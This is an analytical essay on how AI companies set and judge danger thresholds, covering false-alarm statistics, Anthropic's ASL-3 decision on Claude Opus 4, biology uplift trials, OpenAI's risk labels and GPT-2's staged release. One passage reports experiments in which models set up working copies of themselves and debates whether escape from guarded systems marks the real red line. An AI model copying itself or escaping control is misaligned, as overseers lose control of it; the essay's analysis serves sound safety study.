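| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.00001 | practically 0 |

One failed warning at 90% lowers credibility about as much as 46 failed warnings at 5%. Harm moves the odds much further in the other direction. After a 5% warning, it multiplies them by 0.05/0.001, or 50, and undoing that would take about 78 uneventful crossings.

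*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) describes villagers who call a boy an alarmist after his first warning of a 5% chance of a wolf comes to nothing. Only some of them respond to the second, which also comes to nothing, and they all ignore the third and get eaten. The villagers were badly wrong, because two false alarms should have lowered the odds that the chance was 5%, rather than zero, by only about a tenth. A long run of false alarms would justify more doubt. After twenty, someone who began at even odds should put the probability that the boy is right at about 26%, and should start asking where he gets his 5%.

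The answer matters because a 5% estimate can come from different beliefs. The table assumes that every crossing carries the same independent risk of harm. But suppose the warner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems of a certain kind are dangerous, and that, if they are, each crossing has a 10% chance of ending in harm. That also gives 5% for the first crossing. Every uneventful crossing is then evidence that the systems are not dangerous, and after twenty of them the warner's own estimate should have dropped to about 1%. The chance of getting through all twenty without harm is also higher than under the table's assumption, at 56%, so the odds on the warner fall only to 0.57 of what they were. A warner like this loses less credibility but has to keep revising the estimate, and one who still says 5% at the twenty-first crossing has not learned from the first twenty.

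Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues more generally that a single probability is a poor way to talk about AI catastrophe, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. He imagines a die with three of its six faces visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star and up to four could, while a guess based on the visible faces would be one in three. Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

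This is useful to know because the second expert should want more research, and a few uneventful crossings should change their estimate much more than the first expert's. But "I don't know" doesn't settle whether a company should release a model this week, and whoever decides will have to compare the chance of harm with $C/L$ somehow. Lohn's extra questions seem better used alongside the probability than in place of it.

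### Thresholds that nobody can score

The calculation needs a number from the warner, and most thresholds don't come with one. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after the estimate came out, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. He had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their figures ran from 20% to 80%, according to Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin (2018) in the *Harvard Business Review*. In the same essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent later argued for using a few odds expressions with fixed meanings.

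The attack never came. That multiplies the odds favouring the analyst over a sceptic who put the chance of attack at 0.1% by 0.80 if the analyst meant 20%, and by 0.20 if the analyst meant 80%. The published wording fits either figure, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate did badly.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has the same problem. It specifies what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to be harmed or by when. If a year passes without a disaster after the company put Astra at that level, a critic can claim that OpenAI had predicted one, and OpenAI can reply that it thought the chance was only 1%. The precautions give a clue, because a company that follows the cost-loss rule must have thought $p$ was above $C/L$. But outsiders don't know the company's estimates of $C$ and $L$.

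Those same precautions also make a year without harm weaker evidence against the warner. Suppose safeguards stop 80% of the harm. The warner who said 90% should then put the probability of harm at 18%, and the sceptic's 0.1% becomes 0.02%. A year without harm multiplies the odds that the warner is right rather than the sceptic by 0.82 instead of 0.10. For the warner who said 5%, the multiplier is 0.99, so an onlooker learns almost nothing from the year.

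A warner can abuse this by crediting the safeguards with preventing every disaster that doesn't happen. It helps to state two probabilities of disaster in advance, one with the safeguards and one without. A year without a disaster directly tests only the first, though, and the case for the safeguards rested on the second. Testing the second takes other evidence, such as records of attacks that the safeguards blocked, or what happened when somebody released a similar model without them.

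### Moving the line

So far we have assumed that the warner's probabilities are accurate. In practice they come from tests that can't cleanly separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, so a lower threshold catches more harms but also causes more false alarms.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through an example based on a hazard such as freezing days. One day in thirty brings a frost, protection costs a tenth of what an unprotected frost would, and the odds of a warning are ten times as high before a frost as before a mild day. If $F$ is the share of mild days with a warning, the share of frosts with a warning is

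$$H = \frac{10F}{1+9F}$$

Over 3,000 days there would be 100 frosts on average. The total loss in this table is 1 for each missed frost plus 0.1 for each warning.

| Mild days with a warning | Frosts caught | Frosts missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never warn) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2% | 17 | 83 | 58 | 91 |
| 8% | 47 | 53 | 232 | 81 |
| 23% | 75 | 25 | 667 | 99 |
| 50% | 91 | 9 | 1,450 | 163 |
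| 100% (always warn) | 100 | 0 | 2,900 | 300 |

The cheapest threshold is about 8%. More than four in five of its warnings are false alarms, and it still misses over half the frosts. People could reasonably complain that it gives too many warnings or too few, but raising or lowering it would cost more on average.

Stephenson also looked for the warning threshold that best protects against an unusually bad month, and found it at about 23%. At that threshold, the average loss is hardly lower than with no warnings at all, but the number of missed frosts is down to 25. Using that threshold is like buying insurance, and people who worry about irreversible harm from AI have a similar reason to accept more false alarms than the simple rule suggests.

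High stakes don't excuse a bad test, however. If harm is rarer than $C/L$, warnings beat doing nothing only when the test flags harmful cases often enough compared with harmless ones. Where $s$ is the share of cases that end in harm, the condition is

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{C/L}{1-C/L} \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

Suppose the loss is a hundred times the cost of responding, as in Grace's example, and one case in a thousand ends in harm. Warnings are then worth acting on only if the test is at least a little over ten times as likely to flag a harmful case as a harmless one. The frost forecaster's ratio is always below ten, so a village with those odds would do better to ignore a test like that. Grace's 99 false alarms are acceptable only if there is a real attack for every 99 of them, and a poor test can produce thousands for each attack.

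People who set thresholds rarely know $s$ for a new technology. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a forum post with a similar model, compares guessing the odds of disaster twenty times too low with guessing them twenty times too high. With its figures, the low guess can do much more damage, especially when the disaster is very unlikely but very bad. Where the test barely separates the two kinds of case, the post favours a low threshold.

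All these calculations assume that people act on every warning. Roulston and Smith also worked out what happens if they don't. In their simplest version, forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the share of people who respond equals the probability $w$ at which the forecaster starts to warn. A line at 1% then gets a response from 1% of people. If precautions cost next to nothing, the share of harm prevented is

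$$w\,(1-w^2)$$

where the first factor is the response and the second is the share of harms that come with a warning. This is largest at $w = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, even though the cost-loss rule would put the line near zero. The Met Office's early warnings of severe weather used a line of 60%.

The argument for saving one's credibility for a serious threat depends on how common confident forecasts are. If they are common, if false alarms put people off only mildly, and if the loss is a hundred times the cost, raising the warning threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. If confident forecasts are rare and people have little patience, raising it saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster can rarely give. Warnings about AI seem closer to this second case. The response curve is also an assumption, and experiments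 and records of past warnings are needed to show how steeply people's response really falls.

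## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Once someone has chosen a measure and decided how many false alarms to accept, they still have to judge whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. In most of the cases below, the company acted because it could no longer show that its model was below the threshold, not because it had seen the model cross it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

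The best-documented case is Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, the company's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models had run under level 2 (ASL-2). A model needed level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

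The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company had to map the most likely routes to harm and show by testing that the model lacked the skills those routes required. It also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get enough help from a version without safety training, and to forecast whether the results would change before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a long period in which it couldn't rule out the risk, even though models weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

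The test closest to the threshold itself was a small controlled trial described in Anthropic's system card for the model (the report a developer publishes with a new model). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would increase it significantly.

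Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower line, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still thought the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right given how rough the figures were. Each average came with a margin of 13 points. With the other group at 63%, a control score of 12% would have made the improvement more than 5-fold, and a control score of 38% would have made it about 1.7-fold. (With the control group at 25%, the 5-fold line was also out of reach, because a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much.)

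The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above, but so was the previous model |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
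| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Never managed both |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four |

On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic didn't trust the grading much. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, and errors at other steps that would have stopped many attackers. Ho and Berg, at Epoch AI, asked how exactly Anthropic had got from its tests to its conclusion. Anthropic had no formula for this, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) instead cites clearly better results than the previous model's on some tests, and reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from anything they had tried before.

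Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said they weren't sure they could rule out the model helping a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a much more destructive weapon.

Separate AI models, called classifiers, now checked users' requests and Claude's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways round the classifiers. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, so that a thief would need longer to copy it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections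 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

The cost-loss rule needs a single probability of harm to compare with $C/L$. Suppose instead that the evidence leaves a company thinking the probability is somewhere between $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$. The company has ruled the danger out if $p_{\text{high}}$ is below $C/L$, and has shown it to be real if $p_{\text{low}}$ is above. It can do neither when

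$$p_{\text{low}} \;\le\; \frac{C}{L} \;\le\; p_{\text{high}}$$

This is one way to write down Karnofsky's grey zone, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states its thresholds like this. If $C/L$ is 1% and the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, someone whose best guess is 0.5% would do nothing under the simple rule, whereas a company that acts whenever it cannot rule the danger out would add safeguards. That company will have more false alarms, but it can act without first settling the argument about the best guess.

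The date of the crossing therefore depends on the tests as well as the model. Most of the tests that companies had used could only show that the risk was low. While models did worse than experts at virology questions, a company could cite the scores as evidence that the risk was low. Once models beat the experts, the scores no longer supported that claim, but they didn't show that a novice could make a weapon either. Models had already beaten the experts on the image-based questions in the table before Opus 4 existed.

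A company with weak tests should therefore enter the grey zone early, because it can rule out very little. In practice, it may just accept weaker evidence that it hasn't crossed the threshold. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on carrying out laboratory work rather than planning it. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4, and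 none had safety classifiers switched on.

The participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

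Four people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

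The researchers later fitted one statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also got further through the steps of most tasks, and 68.8% of it succeeded at the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

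That upper limit of 2.62 and Anthropic's 2.8-fold line measure different things, so the fact that the first is lower doesn't show that Opus 4 was safe all along. Anthropic's trial scored a whole plan on paper, while Hong and colleagues measured success at separate laboratory tasks, with the equipment provided and the materials already in stock. They simplified some of the tasks, and participants didn't have to combine them into one project. The participants may also have used the models badly. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

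The trial also measured what novices could do with the systems of mid-2025, which are no longer the latest, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

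Even so, the result should have changed some minds. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the expected gap didn't appear. Righetti reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

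A Scale AI study done entirely on computers points the opposite way. Novices with language models outperformed an internet-only group on nearly every task and beat experts on several tests. An evaluator could use that study to argue that the biological threshold had been crossed, and the laboratory trial to argue that it had not. Physical skill may explain much of the difference, but then someone has to decide how much of the danger depends on it, and Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed disagree about that.

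### Karnofsky's objection to a single risk line

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He sees the Opus 4 decision as evidence that he had misunderstood the problem. Anthropic acted in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much further work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

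He once imagined a single threshold that would come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks on the public, and late enough that crossing it would persuade governments to act. He now thinks that was a mistake, because a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. He expects that if the company stopped work during that period, most people would think it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on.

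One biological threshold is a small sample, and it may be easier to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold for some other dangers. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system has shown that it can, whereas nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. But the laboratory trial supports his point about biology, since an expensive and careful experiment did not settle the question.

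### The incentive not to declare

When a company has to judge an unclear case, the consequences for the company matter. Anthropic could manage the consequences of declaring that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The next thresholds, for helping state weapons programmes and for greatly accelerating AI research, would have required much stronger protection against misuse and theft, including theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to provide that within a couple of years without pausing its work or slowing it drastically. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities in that time.

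He describes enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting it.

Anthropic also had the burden of showing that a model with ASL-3 protections was far enough below the thresholds that would require more than ASL-3. Read strictly, the policy could have stopped development because Anthropic didn't know enough to show this, even if nobody had found the model dangerous. A rule to act when in doubt is harder to follow when acting means halting the company's main business rather than adding a filter, because staff then have a strong incentive to feel less doubt.

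*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive. Crossing a higher threshold would bring very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that one had been crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk. Williams and Freund are summarising the company's own case for changing the policy, so this isn't independent confirmation, though they largely accept that case. They add that the policy's escape clause had a similar flaw. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors had none, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the overall danger.

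Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, and the argument that the old rule tempted the company to cheat is convenient for a company that would like a looser one. Still, the admission is unflattering, and it fits what the cost-loss rule predicts when the person who issues a warning also bears the consequences. Outsiders can't check it, because a company that gave in to the pressure would publish much the same report as one whose model was really below the threshold.

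Two obvious ways to weaken the incentive are to make the consequence of crossing a threshold less severe and to let someone else decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic mostly chose the first, and dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund were uneasy about this at first, though they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They came to prefer honesty about the limits to a commitment nobody would keep, but they remain concerned that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

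### OpenAI's High and Critical labels

In July 2025, OpenAI also acted without definitive evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. That level applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI called the decision precautionary.

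In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be very capable but below the High threshold, and expected its models to reach High soon. It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex. Then, in February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it again lacked definitive evidence.

The Critical label for Astra took longer. OpenAI's doubts in early August 2026 would have been enough for the label under the standard it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company didn't announce it until the start of September.

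| Model and label | What the label rested on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Refusals, and expert review of suspicious requests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity (February 2026) | OpenAI could not rule it out | Monitoring, with risky requests sent to a weaker model |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity (September 2026) | A designation that followed more than three weeks of stated doubt | Release from 3 September, with the full hacking abilities kept for a small group of testers |

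OpenAI's delay over Astra is at most weak evidence that it was reluctant to apply the label. The company may have wanted stronger evidence because the label had heavier consequences, as Karnofsky's account would suggest. But it hadn't released Astra yet and needed time to test it. In August it also paused internal Astra work that didn't meet tighter controls, so some precautions came before the label.

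The doubt behind these labels often doesn't reach the public. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, which is a stronger claim than the one in the company's system card. OpenAI has also extended the biological label beyond the product that prompted it. The company applied it to GPT-5's reasoning model in almost the same words, and by February 2026 it was treating High in biology as routine for its recent models. Readers can't tell from the label whether the evidence has become stronger since July 2025 or the company has just kept the precaution.

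### When observers disagree about the line itself

More testing would help settle whether Opus 4 can guide a novice in obtaining a weapon, but it would do less to settle a dispute over self-replication. That dispute began in December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that existing models had already crossed the red line of copying themselves. In their experiments, openly available models that were given software for operating a computer set up working copies of themselves.

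Sceptics objected that the models had access to their own files and nobody was trying to stop them, so making a copy was an ordinary computing task. On this view, the danger lies in a model that can escape from a guarded system, obtain computers to run on and keep its copies going after people start looking for them. The Fudan researchers could reply that a red line should come before all of that is possible, because a warning issued only after a successful escape is too late.

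Both sides can accept the same experimental result but disagree about what "self-replication" meant as a red line, because people who use such phrases rarely say whether the copying has to happen on one machine or across the internet despite attempts to stop it. For a public red line to work, its proponents therefore have to describe in advance the experiment that would count as crossing it.

### Is precautionary crossing the design working?

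Defenders of these policies can say that nothing went wrong in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. A threshold exists to bring in safeguards before harm occurs, so waiting for proof defeats its purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for labelling ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to others. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended it in similar terms in Fortune (2025).

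There is good evidence for this reply. Anthropic's policy already had a rule for this situation, and the company followed it. Safeguards also take months to build and longer to get right, so Righetti thinks companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick the model into helping with weapons stronger than they would otherwise have been, though he is unsure that they were worth the effort. The companies also didn't label every model as over the threshold; Claude Sonnet 4 and two of OpenAI's programming models stayed below it.

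The reply is weaker on how a precaution ends. Anthropic called its measures provisional in May 2025 and said it might remove them. It never announced a finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and by February 2026 it had committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Keeping the protections may well be right, since later models are more capable and the safeguards are now cheap to run. But if nothing could lead a company to lift a precaution, further tests of that threshold no longer affect what the company does.

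The reply is also weaker when precautions are burdensome. Righetti's own proposal, to release models in the meantime and run large trials about twice a year, assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and that a few months of somewhat higher risk are tolerable. Neither assumption holds for a model whose files anyone can download. For the most dangerous capabilities, acting on doubt may mean a long halt, and Karnofsky's account suggests that companies facing one will be slow to admit doubt.

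The reply also treats the threshold only as a trigger for safeguards. Many people hear it as a warning too, and a company that acts when it is unsure will issue many warnings that aren't followed by harm. That is acceptable as long as the public knows what the company claimed. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by publishing with each model whether they have ruled the danger out, can't rule it out, or have positive evidence of it. Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex would both have been listed as "can't rule it out." A later change to "positive evidence" would then be news even if the safeguards stayed the same.

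## Announcing a danger and withholding a model

Publishing the reasons for a precaution helps only if people remember what the company claimed, and in the best-known case many didn't. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released that version in November, and no visible disaster followed. People who distrust AI companies' warnings still cite the episode, as they did in 2026 after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at attacking software.

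### What OpenAI said

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and thought the quality of its samples was unprecedented, but the model was unreliable. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), posted on 14 February, listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonating people online, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version of the model and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run it.

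OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what such models might lead to. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" is a journalist's paraphrase and doesn't appear in the post. A day later The Independent ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this kind of wording an "overwrought headline". In November The Verge reported in a headline that OpenAI had said the model was too dangerous to share, and Slashdot repeated the claim in *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*. In 2026 The Decoder's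 *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still quoted the phrase as OpenAI's.

The paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's doubt and presents a temporary measure as a final judgment. It has some basis, since a company that withholds a model over possible misuse must think that releasing it carries some risk. But the changes could hurt OpenAI's credibility, because an uneventful release discredits a confident warning far more than a doubtful one. OpenAI gave no probability, so readers who saw only the headlines could easily assume a high one.

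*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported on 15 February that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly badly to the announcement. Some thought the model was nothing special, or that OpenAI could only be after publicity. IEEE Spectrum described an overblown media reaction and complaints about self-promotion. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

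### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions, pausing after each, and share the biggest ones early with selected researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the pauses gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

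| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | 8% | not given |
| 355 million | May | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1,558 million | 5 November | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early posts call the three smaller versions 117M, 345M and 762M. The date for the full model comes from Synced (2019).)

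The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who worked with OpenAI on whether GPT-2 could fool people. In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. According to a footnote, a person generated the samples and picked some to show to readers, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% is therefore a fair test of what a propaganda office could do with GPT-2 and a human editor, but much weaker evidence about a program that posts thousands of articles unsupervised. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported the finding without mentioning the selection.

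OpenAI drew different conclusions from the two Cornell results. In August it wrote that findings like the 72% made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that the scores in the table made it more inclined to release the full model, because people found it only slightly more credible than the 774M version. Both conclusions are defensible. Once the 774M version was public, it made sense to ask how much the full model would add, and 0.19 points out of ten isn't much. But the baseline had moved, because OpenAI was comparing the full model only with the version it had just released.

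Detecting machine-written text was hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output and said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. It had suggested in August that a working system might need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Such high accuracy matters because people wrote most online text, at least in 2019. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from a machine and the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. In 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 genuine posts, so 84% of its alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% of its alarms would be false.

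Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. The group trained it further on texts from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and got models that could write propaganda for each. They did not show that anyone had tried this.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, helped put an open copy of GPT-2 online. By November other developers had released language models larger than the one OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

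When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't know about every threat and that a determined attacker could copy the model without waiting for a release.

### Why nobody saw much harm

The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of such models became more reliable and coherent. The 72% is only weak evidence against this explanation, because having to read through the output and choose the good parts would reduce the work a propagandist saved.

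The delay probably did not prevent the harm. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, so if the delay had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have come soon afterwards. According to Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, the misuses that OpenAI had listed did eventually appear, but mostly much later and with much better systems.

A more modest claim is that the delay helped people prepare. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, credited OpenAI with starting a necessary conversation about when to restrict access to AI research. It noted that the company Hugging Face had limited its release of a chatbot and explained how people might misuse it, and that the developers of GROVER, a similar language model, had withheld their largest version. Researchers did change their behavior, but this doesn't show that the preparations prevented any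 harm. Cohen thought that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting their own output.

The Decoder suggests that the feared harms failed to appear partly because alternatives to GPT-2 were already available. This doesn't quite explain their absence, because if GPT-2 had been dangerous, people could have done the same harm with equivalent models. The availability of substitutes explains why withholding GPT-2 made little difference, but not why nobody did much damage with any of these models. If anything, it makes the weakness of the whole generation a better explanation.

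Some harm may also have gone unrecorded. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums for signs of misuse, and they acknowledge that governments and other skilled actors are harder to observe. Misuse involving fake text is also harder to spot than most dangers, because it leaves little trace if readers believe the text and detectors often miss it. OpenAI's failure to find cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none, but better evidence that there was no misuse on a scale that would have been hard to overlook.

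The best explanation for the record is that the models were weak and some small misuse went unnoticed. The harms did come later, but that does little to justify the 2019 decision, because withholding GPT-2 for nine months could hardly have prevented what people did years afterwards with other models.

### A judgement about one model

In 2019, OpenAI had no fixed threshold for withholding a model, so it decided what to do with GPT-2 after examining it. In May it listed some of the factors behind its release of the 355M version, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the work, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts thought. It gave no values for any of them. In August it warned that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774M version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't specify which findings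 or how much misuse.

GPT-2 is therefore an example of a public warning followed by no visible harm, not of a fixed threshold that failed. It is relevant to thresholds in a narrower way, because a company that declares a model over its threshold is also announcing a danger, and journalists may shorten that announcement as they shortened OpenAI's.

The episode gives some support to setting a line beforehand. Suppose OpenAI had said in February that it would withhold any model whose articles readers believed as often as those in the New York Times. In the Cornell study, the credibility figures were 72% for the model and 83% for the Times, so OpenAI could have released the model because it was below the stated line. Instead, the release looked to many people like a retreat. But OpenAI would have had to guess the right measure in advance, and credibility may not have been it. Clark came to think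 that ease of use mattered a great deal.

### Clark's reassessment

Clark co-wrote the February 2019 post. He left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) reviewed the decision five years later. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but later and, so far, with less effect than he and his colleagues had expected. He said the internet "still has integrity". He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been one that OpenAI didn't list, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online.

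OpenAI had good ideas about how the model could be misused, but he thinks part of its mistake was misjudging who would misuse it. It had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, and few groups in the world had that much skill and money. Misuse became common only when people could use models through very simple tools such as ChatGPT.

Clark also regrets how little evidence OpenAI offered. The study of synthetic news articles gave people something to argue about, but OpenAI ran no experiment to support its claim about impersonation. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to replicate it than a normal open release would have, some of them to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, and language models were attracting a lot of interest anyway.

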